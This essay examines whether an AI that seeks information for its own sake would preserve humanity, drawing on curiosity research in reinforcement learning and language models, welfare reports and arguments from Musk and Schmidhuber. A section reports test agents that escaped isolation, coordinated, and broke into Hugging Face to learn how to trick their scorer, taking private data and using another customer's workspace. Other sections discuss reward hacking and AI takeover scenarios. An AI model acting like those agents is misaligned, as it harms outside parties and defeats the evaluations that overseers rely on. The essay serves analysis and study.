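Looks thanks both Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for discussing the problem but doesn't report what Schmidhuber thought of it. One possible reply is in the 2008 paper, where the agent loses interest in data that takes more effort to make compressible than other data does. But the device takes little effort to run once someone has built it, so the agent wouldn't lose interest for that reason.

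Schmidhuber's recent work goes in the opposite direction from weighting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Position*, call for AI systems that judge for themselves what they could learn from, without people filtering the data. A machine may well need this to keep improving on its own, but human filtering would also throw out the million scrambled 1s.

### Why prediction error is fooled by noise

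Computing compression progress takes a lot of processing, because it means repeatedly testing the compressor on everything the agent has seen. Prediction error takes much less. The agent predicts what it will see next, and gets more reward the larger its error. Schmidhuber's first curious systems, in 1990, worked this way. He later admitted that the approach was optimistic, because it assumed that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high.

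To see what goes wrong, suppose an agent can look at a lamp or at one dot on an untuned television. The lamp flashes according to a rule the agent can learn, while the dot is black or white at random. The agent's prediction error, measured in bits, is the same for both at first.

| Look | Error on the lamp | Error on the dot | Improvement on the lamp | Improvement on the dot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
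| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At first, the agent has no reason to prefer the lamp or the dot. As it learns the lamp's rule, its errors there shrink, and so does its reward, but its error on the dot stays at 1 bit forever. An agent rewarded for errors will therefore leave the lamp just as it starts to understand it and keep watching the television. The entropy-seeking agent has the same weakness. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, attribute this weakness to a failure to separate uncertainty that learning can reduce from uncertainty that it can't.

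An agent rewarded for improving its predictions watches a lamp until it has learned the lamp's rule. After that, neither the lamp nor random noise earns it any reward. Schmidhuber switched to this kind of reward in 1991. His new system had a second network that learned to predict how much the predictor would change. Noise changed the predictor in all directions but had little effect in the long run, and the second network could learn this. In a 1995 version, the reward was information gain, the distance between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation.

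Researchers had an answer to the noise problem almost from the start, but it has been hard to use. Herrmann and Schmidhuber give three reasons. What counts as interesting keeps changing as the agent learns. Measuring progress on a single task can take a whole round of training. When a network learns from thousands of examples at once, it is very hard to tell which of them improved it.

Other methods try to get the benefit of measuring progress without measuring it directly. One trains several predictors and rewards the agent for finding things on which their predictions differ. After enough training on static, the predictors should all converge on the same best guess, an even grey, and the reward should disappear. While there is still a rule to learn, their predictions will usually be wrong in different ways. Another method rewards the agent for visiting places it has rarely been. But in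 a rich environment the agent almost never sees exactly the same thing twice, so the designers have to decide which differences count.

### Curious agents in video games

The best-known experiments used video games. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) still rewarded prediction error but tried to filter out the noise. One network took two successive frames of a game and predicted which button the agent had pressed between them. This required it to pick out the parts of the picture that the agent's actions affected, but not irrelevant details such as leaves blowing in the background. A second network predicted only those parts of the next frame, and its error was the agent's reward.

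With no reward for points or progress, the agent learned to get through more than 30 per cent of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and to dodge or kill enemies. It got no reward for staying alive, but dying sent it back to the start of the level, which it had already seen. In another test, white noise covered 40 per cent of the screen. The agent still found its way through a maze, while a version that predicted every pixel did badly.

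In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues ran agents rewarded only for curiosity in 54 environments. Many did surprisingly well at games whose scores they never saw, and in *Super Mario Bros.* they discovered 11 levels. When two curious agents played each other at Pong, they kept the ball in play instead of trying to win, and the rallies grew so long that the software running the game broke down.

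The successes depended on how the games were designed, so they don't show that curiosity leads to sensible behavior in general. Burda and colleagues point out that game designers arrange their games to lead players from one new thing to the next. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the new scenery is always further along the level, so an agent that wants new scenery will go where the designer wanted players to go.

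They also showed a case where it doesn't, by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The filter from 2017 offers little protection here, because the agent's actions now affect the picture. Agents with the television learned to reach the end of the maze far more slowly than agents without it, though some got there eventually.

Later that year, four researchers including Burda and Edwards replaced the prediction of the future with a different task. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, a network with fixed random settings turns each frame into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce the list. It gets better at this for frames like those it has seen often, so a large error means the agent has found something new. The right answer depends only on the frame in front of the agent, which means that it doesn't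 matter how unpredictable the next frame is. (Static could still attract the agent, because each frame of it is new.)

They tested this in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game where players can go a long time without scoring. This time they rewarded the agents for scoring points as well as for curiosity.

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent with no curiosity reward | 2,497 |
| Agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next frame | 400 |
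| Agent rewarded by the new method | 8,152 |
| Average human | 4,753 |

Later systems have far surpassed these scores, but the comparison is still useful because it shows that the choice of curiosity reward matters. One curiosity reward more than tripled the agent's score, while another left the score much lower than it was with no curiosity reward.

Even the successful agent behaved oddly once it had collected all the points it knew how to get, jumping back and forth over a rolling skull that could kill it. Surviving close to danger is difficult, so the agent had rarely seen those situations, and they kept earning it a curiosity reward.

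Each of these designers chose a formula that rewards exploration in ordinary surroundings. They didn't intend to build a machine that watches television, plays endless rallies or dances with skulls. When an agent found another source that scored higher, it was often one the designers would have found dull, like the static or the scrambled 1s. Curiosity rewards can clearly be useful, but a designer can't tell from the formula what the agent will end up studying. This is a problem for a plan that relies on a curious AI choosing to study people.

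### Curiosity rewards for language models

Since 2025, researchers have added curiosity rewards to the training of language models, mostly to help them solve problems. A model rewarded only for correct answers tends to settle early on one way of answering and stop trying others. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) added two bonuses to the reward for a correct answer in mathematics. The first was larger when the model assigned a low probability to its own answer. The second was based on a network that made several estimates of how well the model would do, and was larger when those estimates disagreed.

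With the bonuses, the models did modestly better on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, scoring about 3 points higher. But the bonuses only loosely resemble curiosity. The first rewards the model for saying things it would not normally say, whether or not it learns anything from them. Alone, it would presumably favor gibberish, the language-model version of static. Dai and colleagues also found that ordinary training could make a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. The first bonus works against this because it gives the least to wrong answers that the model is sure of.

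In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for learning about the person it was talking to. After each turn, a separate part of the system predicted what kind of user this was, and the model earned a reward if the prediction had improved. The model learned to get people to say more about themselves, and it became better at personalizing recommendations and adapting lessons to different learning styles.

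This is the closest engineers have come to building what the hypothesis describes. The model did seek information from people, but it did so because its designers had limited its curiosity to them. Its interest in a user also ends once its guess is right, because it gets no more reward for improving the guess.

A more ambitious idea is to let a language model write its own training data, learn from it, and write more. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that the simple version fails because training on its own output makes a model worse, a problem called "model collapse". They think the model needs a way to tell in advance which data it could still learn from. Compression progress doesn't provide this, because the model can measure it only after learning from the data.

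To study whether past progress predicts future progress, researchers imagined an agent that looks for better explanations of some data, allowing explanations to become more complicated one bit at a time. Under two of their three assumptions about what data the world contains, the chance of another discovery roughly halves with every bit added since the last one. After 10 bits without success, it is about one in a thousand. The size of earlier discoveries hardly affects this chance. The agent should therefore work on whatever has most recently taught it something. The researchers checked the pattern on three simple kinds of computer program, but not on language models.

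An agent's assumptions about data strongly affect how much more it expects to discover. Suppose it has 100 bits of data that it might still be able to explain. If it assumes that data with short explanations is more probable, it should think another discovery about 99 times as likely as if it assumes only that short data is more probable, and it should expect to save about 2,500 times as many bits. Under the third assumption, that data that is quick to compute is more probable, it should expect to save almost nothing more. Two equally capable agents could therefore make different choices about whether to keep studying a subject after progress stalls.

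An agent that chose its sources by returning to whatever taught it something most recently would have no reason to leave Yudkowsky's device, because the device has always recently revealed a key. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's proofs don't cover this case, since they concern an agent that thinks longer about data it already has, while the device keeps supplying new data.

Some researchers avoid such problems by using a language model to pick interesting tasks, since it has learned human ideas of what is interesting from human writing. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice but doubt that it will work indefinitely. Today's AI systems learn differently from people and have different knowledge, so a task that teaches a person something may teach a machine nothing, and vice versa. Herrmann and Schmidhuber think humans and machines might eventually find the same things interesting,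 but they don't assume it.

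## Whether current language models and AI agents seek information they do not need

Unlike a monkey, a language model can say that it finds something interesting, which makes it harder to study. It learned to write from people, many of whom describe being fascinated by octopuses or prime numbers, and it can produce the same sentences whether or not it would do anything to learn more about either. Developers also train chatbots to have an appealing manner, which can include showing interest in whatever the user brings up.

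As with pigeons and people, the test is whether a model gives up task success, money or limited time for a fact with no bearing on its task. Suppose a model has ten searches to find a good hotel. If it spends four on the town's medieval history and books a worse hotel as a result, that is some evidence of curiosity. Saying that the town sounds fascinating after booking the best hotel is not evidence, because the model gave up nothing to learn about the town.

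Some research on "curiosity" in language models measures only how they talk. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025), annotators checked whether a model's reply contained at least one question that sought information. When told that football matches in Brazil come with unusual social rituals, a model counted as curious if it asked about the rituals, but not if it said it was intrigued and then described them itself. This test is stricter than counting enthusiastic words, but a model doesn't have to give anything up to ask a question.

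A model may also ask questions because they keep people talking. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) found that users engaged more richly after a model asked a curiosity-oriented question, which gives developers a reason to train models to ask such questions. The paper uses "model curiosity" only for observable behavior and makes no claim about what happens inside the model.

### Exploring when it pays

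The simplest tests of exploration use imaginary slot machines with unknown payouts. A player who always picks the machine that has paid best so far may never find a better one. She can explore at random or deliberately try the machines she knows least about, which researchers call directed exploration. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that models that reasoned before answering did as much directed exploration as people when the payouts stayed the same, but explored less effectively than people when the payouts changed over time. Anything a player learns about the machines can help her win, so this task can't show whether a model values information for its own sake.

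Agents sometimes fail to use even very useful information. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested language models that run commands on a computer. They placed a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to find it, either in a file called "solution" or behind a command that the help page described.

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
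|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench: varied command-line tasks | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing software | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld: everyday tasks such as email | Over 90% | At most 6% |

In almost all its AppWorld runs, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b encountered a notice that a command would return the complete solution. It used the command in about one of every 200 runs.

When gpt-oss-120b had more room to reason, it used more of the solutions it came across. On Terminal-Bench, the share rose from 18 per cent with little reasoning to 46 per cent with a lot. Inattention therefore seems a more likely reason for leaving a solution unused than a belief that using it would be cheating, though the experiment doesn't rule out the second explanation. Agents also used the solutions more often when they had no special tool for editing files. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with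 such a tool start using it straight away instead of looking around first.

They also trained versions of one model on different sets of tasks and compared two of them on AppWorld. The version trained on AppWorld solved 44 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt, while the other, trained on more varied tasks, solved 35 per cent. But the AppWorld version used the planted solutions less often, in 3.7 per cent of runs compared with 6.3 per cent, and it solved slightly fewer tasks when each version had ten attempts per task. This modestly supports the idea that a system that can succeed in training without exploring won't learn to explore. None of these models was among the most capable available at the time, and stronger ones may notice more.

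An agent can also get information by asking its user. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had agents ask a question only if the answer's expected value outweighed the trouble to the user. They tested this method in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives, and beat them by up to 1.36 points of utility when questions were a large burden on the user. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) similarly gives agents calibrated probabilities so that they can judge whether exploring further is worthwhile. Both methods bring language models closer to Good's ideal agent, which never spends effort on a fact that can't improve a choice, and agents that sought more information out of curiosity would score lower.

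### Exploring when nothing requires it

A better test lets the model decide what to do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which players brew six potions. On each of 144 turns, the player picks a potion and guesses its recipe, which is two or four ingredients in the right order. The player learns only whether the guess was correct. After the game, players take a surprise test on all the recipes. The 175 human players got no extra pay or course credit for learning any recipe, so those who learned several presumably wanted to.

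We can compare the players with an agent that seeks only information gain. A two-ingredient potion has 12 possible recipes, so a first guess gives about 0.41 bits of information on average. A four-ingredient potion has 24, so a first guess gives 0.25 bits. If we ignore hidden links between the recipes, it makes sense for such an agent to start with an easier, two-ingredient potion. Once it has found the recipe, brewing that potion again gives no information, so it should move on to another.

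Most of the five models didn't behave this way. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B brewed successful potions more often than people did, but scored lower in the test. They tended to find a recipe that worked and keep using it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, did badly in both parts. People guessed correctly only 40 per cent of the time during the game, then scored 64 per cent on the potions they had been able to practise.

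Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It learned nearly every recipe and rotated through the potions much as people did, although its choices were less varied. This behavior is the closest to curiosity in any of these experiments. It could also be imitation, since people who write about games with six potions usually try all six, or the model may have predicted that it would be tested.

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main experiment. When the researchers asked the models to think step by step, GPT-5 and Qwen3 did somewhat better in the test, but GPT-5 chose its potions much as before. The models therefore showed little tendency to seek information they did not need, though these results come from 2025 models playing one small game. In a different task, most of the models again differed from people in how they chose goals.

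### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a language model will pay for information it can't use. In the nearest study, *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave models choices between travel options and inferred from their answers how much they would pay for each feature. The prices inferred for the larger models were meaningful, though some were systematically off. Researchers could offer a model useless facts in the same way, or adapt the lottery in which people gave up a few cents to learn early whether they had won.

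It would be hard to make a model give up anything real for information. A model loses nothing by spending imaginary cents, and one whose training data describes the human experiments may repeat what people did. It would be better to make the model give up some of what its training has made it pursue, such as success at a task with a limited number of steps.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, show that a stated preference can mean little. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings correctly predicted about 94 per cent of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. In the main comparison, the prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if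 the model won. Three other models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the prompts said.

| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome or a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" as a description of the model | 61.2% |
| A plea to do well or no plea | 76.8% |

The models did better work when a prompt pushed them to, but promising them an outcome they ranked highly made no detectable difference. None of the outcomes was about information, but the result suggests that a questionnaire may be a poor measure of curiosity, because a model could consistently choose to learn about black holes over anything else on a list and still not work harder for the chance.

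Researchers would also need to know whether a model valued the information as a means to something else. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes 20 imaginary situations, each with two possible results. The larger the model, the better one could predict how much it valued a situation from how much it valued the results and how probable they were. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. A similar test might show whether a model still ranked learning something highly when learning it no longer led to anything else. This would remove the information's use, as with the driver and the child, but it would still test stated preferences.

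### What developers report about their models' preferences

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published results on what its models prefer. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a report that a developer releases with a new model) includes a welfare assessment with a section on task preferences. According to the online summary *Task Preferences*, Anthropic measured these with pairwise choices among 3,600 synthetic tasks. In all the models it tested, the best predictors of preference were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. Mythos Preview had the strongest preference for difficulty, and it was the first model with a significant preference for tasks that involved complexity and autonomous exploration. (The same summary's *Overview* says the first was for difficulty, so one of the two pages is probably wrong.)

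The model's favourite tasks included ethical dilemmas with high stakes, introspection about AI, and inventing fictional worlds. A model can write about all of these intellectual topics without finding anything out. A task can also be difficult without producing information anyone wanted, as with some hard proofs. Developers train models to be helpful and harmless, so a preference for helpful and harmless tasks may show only that the training worked.

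Anthropic also had Eleos AI Research, an outside AI welfare research organisation, interview the model. The summary's page on *Eleos AI Research* quotes it as saying "I notice something that seems like curiosity", though it routinely hedged such remarks. Eleos found it much less suggestible about welfare than the earlier Claude Opus 4. The page on *Model Welfare* gives other reasons to take this model's reports slightly more seriously. Its answers were less formulaic, and its stated preferences correlated with readings of its internal representations of emotion.

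Outsiders have been more sceptical. The forum post *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare* argues that a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, seems to have learned to give approved answers about itself. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that Opus 5 put the chance that its own interests matter morally at 41 per cent. Its estimate fell to between 15 and 35 per cent after it got access to material including the draft system card and Anthropic's internal documents. The change may be a reasonable response to new evidence, but a self-report that depends this much on what the model has just read is a poor guide to any lasting desire.

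Questionnaires written for people have a similar weakness. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) points out that the questions make it obvious which trait they measure, so a model can give the socially desirable answer. Curiosity is a very desirable trait. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a mismatch between what models say about themselves and how they behave. The welfare assessments are therefore better evidence of how developers have taught models to describe themselves than of what the models would give up to learn something.

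### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get information. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a colleague from Redwood Research and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

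Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They had found a way to get the answers by cheating, but they thought the automatic scorer would check how they got them. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. METR had AI systems sort the reasons for joining the attack that 100 of the agents gave in their written reasoning. An agent could have more than one reason.

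| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the agents, the main reason was to understand the scorer or get its source code. METR didn't have time to check the sorting in detail. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), one investigator's short summary of the report, says the agents most often wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it.

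This is information as a means. One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might also be connected to the programs it had to break into. When other agents looked and found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as the driver does when a passenger knows the road. (It may just have run out of budget, since its record ends soon afterwards.)

A few signs suggest something closer to curiosity. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and broadly hoped to find something interesting to share. In METR's paraphrase, one agent decided to do a piece of work for its "intellectual value" and because it might help another agent. But looking around for something useful is also a sensible response to an impossible task, and this may be all that the 44 agents that explored opportunistically were doing.

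Some agents even risked their own chance of success so that the others could learn something. The test for curiosity requires an agent to give up something it cares about for information, and these agents did. But the information was obviously useful to the other agents, and some of the volunteers already thought they would probably fail.

These agents behaved very differently from the ones that ignored ready-made solutions. Most of them were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI called "highly persistent", and METR thinks that impossible tasks lead agents to explore widely. How much information an agent seeks seems to depend heavily on its model and on whether the agent is stuck.

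As far as METR could tell, the check the agents wanted to get around didn't exist, and the answers they had obtained by cheating would have been accepted. Knowing how the scorer worked would therefore have helped them only by showing them that they could stop. Instead, they obtained private database records and repositories from Hugging Face, which had to shut them out. They shared this material with one another and also used a cloud workspace that belonged to another company's customer.

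Agents often recognised that this was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but their doubts rarely stopped them. One agent refused to join in, and another continued but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. An agent can therefore harm people while looking for information even if it doesn't value information for its own sake.

### What xAI has documented

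If any developer were training a model to be curious, one would expect it to be xAI. In April 2023, Musk said he wanted to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe", according to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*. Three years later, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) described its product as a "helpful, truth-seeking AI assistant" for everyday and professional tasks such as writing, coding and translation. The card lists the initial training data as public data, data from third parties and data generated by xAI. Apart from the word "truth-seeking", the product description and the training data could be those of almost any chatbot.

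Truth-seeking also differs from curiosity. An assistant can care a lot about giving accurate answers without ever looking into anything that nobody has asked about, and a curious assistant might still lie to its users about what it found.

Musk plans to use curiosity as a safety measure, so xAI's safety documents are an obvious place to look for it. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, Nolan reported in Fortune (*Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025). That November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) listed three kinds of behavior the company measures for safety: potential for abuse, concerning propensities, and capabilities with both good and harmful uses. A lack of curiosity could count as a concerning propensity, but that would be an unusual use of the term. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) describes measures to stop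 people from using its models for weapons of mass destruction and large-scale violence, and says the company watches how the public uses Grok on the social network X. These sensible precautions would apply equally to a model with no curiosity.

The cards for newer models are longer, but xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) each devote only about a page to the model's development and training before turning to coding tests. The Grok 4.6 card also includes results on MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure, and DeepSearchQA, which tests how well it can research difficult questions. These results are relevant to an assistant that seeks the truth on request, but they would not show whether Grok seeks information when nobody has asked for it.

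xAI doesn't appear to have published any account of rewarding Grok for curiosity, or any test of whether Grok seeks information it has no use for. The company could be doing both without saying so, since developers keep much of their training secret. Musk was still promoting the idea in October 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether xAI is acting on it.

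## The argument that an information-seeking AI would keep people

Suppose xAI or another company builds an AI that wants information for its own sake. People will be worth keeping as data sources only if the AI can go on learning more from them than from whatever else it could do with their planet.

People who expect an information-seeking AI to keep humanity usually give one or two reasons each, but the reasons are stronger together. Human civilisation is probably the most complicated thing the AI can reach. No summary captures all of it, and there may be no way to find out what it will do next except to wait and see. The AI couldn't recover civilisation after destroying it, and it can't predict what it will want to learn about people in a thousand years. Keeping people would also take very little of a powerful AI's resources, so by wiping them out it would gain almost nothing and lose a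 source of knowledge it couldn't replace.

### Musk's case that humanity is interesting

In the 2023 talk that Shin reported, Musk said that humanity is probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined. In February 2026 he told Patel that Mars is "kind of boring" compared with Earth because it is a bunch of rocks. In July, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he said that the most important thing for AI safety is to make AI maximally truth-seeking and curious, and that such an AI "will foster humanity". He attributed this view to his "biological neural net", presumably meaning his intuition.

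Musk gave Patel a more step-by-step argument. He said that an AI that wants to understand the universe has to exist and be curious, and that its curiosity will include where humanity goes next. Patel objected that Soviet and Nazi scientists discovered new physics, so someone can be rigorous about physics without being good more broadly. Patel asked why a truth-seeking AI would care about human consciousness. Musk answered that it would have to be curious about everything in the universe, and added that these were probabilities, not certainties. His argument therefore requires an AI that is curious about every subject, but the curious machines that researchers have built tended to fixate on whatever scored best.

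Another problem with comparing people with rocks is that it measures how much there was to learn at the start, while an agent that seeks information gain cares about how much it will learn from its next observation. A Londoner may spend her holiday in a much duller town for the same reason, because she already knows London. An AI that has read most of what people have written, and has seen very little of Mars, might learn more from an hour on Mars than from another hour studying people.

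Musk has a stronger argument about how little an AI would gain by eliminating people. He told Patel that it would free up resources for only a tiny number of extra robots, all identical to each other. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, a Lex Fridman Podcast episode recorded in 2018, Schmidhuber says the rest of the solar system gets 2 billion times more solar energy than Earth does. An AI that could use all of that energy would give up about one part in 2 billion by leaving Earth alone, which as a share of a £40,000 salary is two thousandths of a penny.

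But this applies to an AI that has already spread through the solar system. An AI that still depends on Earth's power stations, mines and factories has to share them with eight billion people. Sparing humanity would require the AI to give up the most at the beginning, when it has the fewest alternatives. The robots also need not be identical. Patel suggested that the AI could make a million varieties, though he allowed that it might keep people as well.

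Musk's more recent statements don't strengthen the argument. According to the Chinese news site Sina, he told Isaacson in an interview only that a curious AI might prefer to see humanity develop and reach other planets. Huxiu's summary of the same interview calls human civilisation a high-value evolutionary sample, but the phrase is Huxiu's. According to a December 2026 report on the Chinese site ifeng, Musk gave a different reason to keep people in a podcast from the American magazine Tablet. He argued that people are civilisation's safety net because they have proved themselves on Earth, whereas nobody has yet shown that digital superintelligence is reliable. That would make people valuable as a backup, whether or not anyone could learn anything from them.

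Asked about aliens on the same podcast, he said people may be too primitive to interest more advanced life, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. In ifeng's account, he compared the aliens to travellers who sail past an island of chimpanzees, take one look and leave. This is a reasonable guess about aliens, and it seems to apply to a superintelligence too.

### Schmidhuber's prediction that the interest will fade

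Schmidhuber expects AIs' interest in people to fade. In 2017 he told The Hindu that AIs will be "super interested in us" as long as they don't understand life and civilisation, but that in the long run they will be much more interested in other AIs. A year later, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AIs will at first be fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilisation, but "once they understand it, they lose interest", as anyone does with things they understand.

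This follows from his own theory of curiosity and is consistent with the limit on how much an ideal knowledge-seeker can learn about any one thing.

In his 2017 interview with BCG, Schmidhuber said most beings are mainly interested in those like themselves, because those are the ones they can work with or compete against. Politicians watch other politicians, and frogs watch other frogs. On this account, AIs could turn their attention to each other long before they had learned all they could about people, because other AIs mattered more to their plans.

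He doesn't find this alarming. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people get "some sort of protection through lack of interest", since the AIs will move out to where the energy is. But in the same interview he called it inconceivable that AIs would not expand, because they need matter and energy, and he expected them to fill the visible universe. He imagined trillions of different kinds of AI competing. If each of a trillion kinds had only a one in a billion chance of wanting what Earth is made of, about a thousand would want it, and their lack of interest in people would not protect the planet.

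His forecast could still leave people valuable as data for a long time, because he doesn't say how long complete understanding will take. It might take very little time or a very long time, depending on whether people can be summarised and how quickly they repeat themselves.

### Whether anything less than a person will do

The forum essay *AI Needs Us?* argues that the AI will never finish modeling humanity, because no model of humanity is the same as humanity itself. The author supports this with Kolmogorov complexity. If data is random or complex enough, no program shorter than the data can produce it. The author thinks this may be true of a human life, so that nothing shorter than the life itself would capture every moment and thought.

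Most possible strings of data are like this. There are 2ⁿ different strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than 10 bits shorter than that. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

But a typical string, unlike records of people, looks like random noise. Letters picked at random carry 4.7 bits each, while the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries about one bit per letter. A good enough compressor could therefore shrink a novel to around a fifth of its size. People's days are also repetitive. Some part of a life probably can't be compressed, but that part is much smaller than the whole.

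The larger problem is that data can be impossible to shorten and still easy to copy. A file of a million coin tosses can't be summarized, but anyone can copy it to a memory stick without losing anything. Kolmogorov complexity measures how much storage the AI would need for a complete record of a person, not whether it would still need the person once it had that record.

No general method can prove that a piece of data has no shorter description, which slightly strengthens the essay's argument. Schmidhuber makes a similar point about physics on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Nobody has shown that quantum events are truly random, and they could be the output of a short program, as the digits of pi are, so he thinks scientists have to keep looking. An AI could never be sure that it had found every regularity in human behaviour either, but it could do much of its searching in recordings of people.

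A recording contains only the past, so the essay's argument also depends on the AI being unable to work out what people will do next. The essay bases this claim on computational irreducibility, an idea from the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram. A process is irreducible if the only way to learn what it will do is to go through it step by step.

Wolfram's best-known example, Rule 30, starts with a row of white cells that has a single black cell in it. To colour each cell in the next row, look at the three cells above it. If the middle or right one is black, use the opposite of the left one's colour. Otherwise copy the left one. With 1 for black, the first four rows are:

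| Row | Cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 3 | 11001 |
| 4 | 1101111 |

The middle cell goes 1, 1, 0, 1 and continues with no obvious pattern. Nobody has found a much quicker way to get its millionth value than working through the rows before it.

*AI Needs Us?* conflates computational irreducibility with high Kolmogorov complexity. Rule 30 is irreducible as far as anyone knows, but its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, since the rule fits in three sentences. An agent that wanted compression progress would have nothing more to gain from Rule 30 once it found the rule, even though it would still have to run the rule to find out what the billionth row looked like.

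Irreducibility also doesn't imply that the AI needs the original process. If someone laid out Rule 30 in tiles on a floor, a computer would still have to compute every row to predict the pattern, but it could do so far faster than the tiler could lay them. The essay's author accepts that a fully detailed simulation of people may be possible, but objects that the simulated people would be conscious. That objection concerns what happens to the simulated people, and doesn't make the original people any more informative.

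The essay's best support comes from chaos, the tendency of tiny differences to grow until they change the outcome. Suppose each collision on a billiard table multiplies any error in a ball's position by ten. If the AI knows where the ball is to within a millionth of a millimetre, the error after eight collisions is 10 centimetres, about twice the width of a ball. Measuring a thousand times more precisely delays an error of that size by only three collisions. The essay cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry that by the ninth collision, a prediction has to include the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and by the 56th, every particle in the universe.

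If people are anything like this, no copy will match the original for long, however good it is, so an AI that wanted to know what actual people will do in 200 years would have to keep actual people.

### Why unpredictable people might not be worth studying

An AI might not want to know that. Watching a game of billiards is the only way to find out where the balls end up, but a physicist who has watched a thousand games learns nothing about mechanics from the next one.

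For any observation of a person, we can separate what is unpredictable from what there is to learn:

information gain = H(what she does) − H(what she does, given how she works)

H is entropy, and the second term is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who understood her completely. Suppose her canteen serves eight dishes, and at first the AI considers them equally likely, which is 3 bits of entropy. Someone who knew her tastes perfectly could narrow it down to four equally likely dishes, or 2 bits. The AI can therefore learn at most 1 bit about her, on average, from her first lunch. Once it knows her tastes, every later lunch still has 2 bits of entropy, but its information gain is zero.

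So unpredictability alone gives an agent that seeks information gain no reason to keep her, and an agent that only wanted as much data as possible would prefer an eight-sided die.

damianreloaded101 makes a subtler version of the case in a March 2026 blog post, *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?*, arguing that people who defy an AI's expectations show it where its model fails. This is sometimes true, but if the AI gives a person a 25 per cent chance of choosing each of four dishes, none of those choices will show that it was wrong. People are useful for finding errors only while the AI's model of them has errors to find. damianreloaded101 writes that the value of people may be "contingent rather than permanent", because better simulations would weaken the case for keeping them.

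*AI Needs Us?* also responds to the objection that a rough model of people would be good enough. It argues that complex systems have rare but critical events, so a small invention or cultural shift could upset the AI's forecasts. This seems right about today's world, where one person's idea can change an economy. But the AI would need these forecasts because people could affect its plans. If it controlled the economy, a new fashion in Lisbon would upset few of those plans, so it would have less reason to predict fashions.

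### Digits of pi and things designed to be interesting

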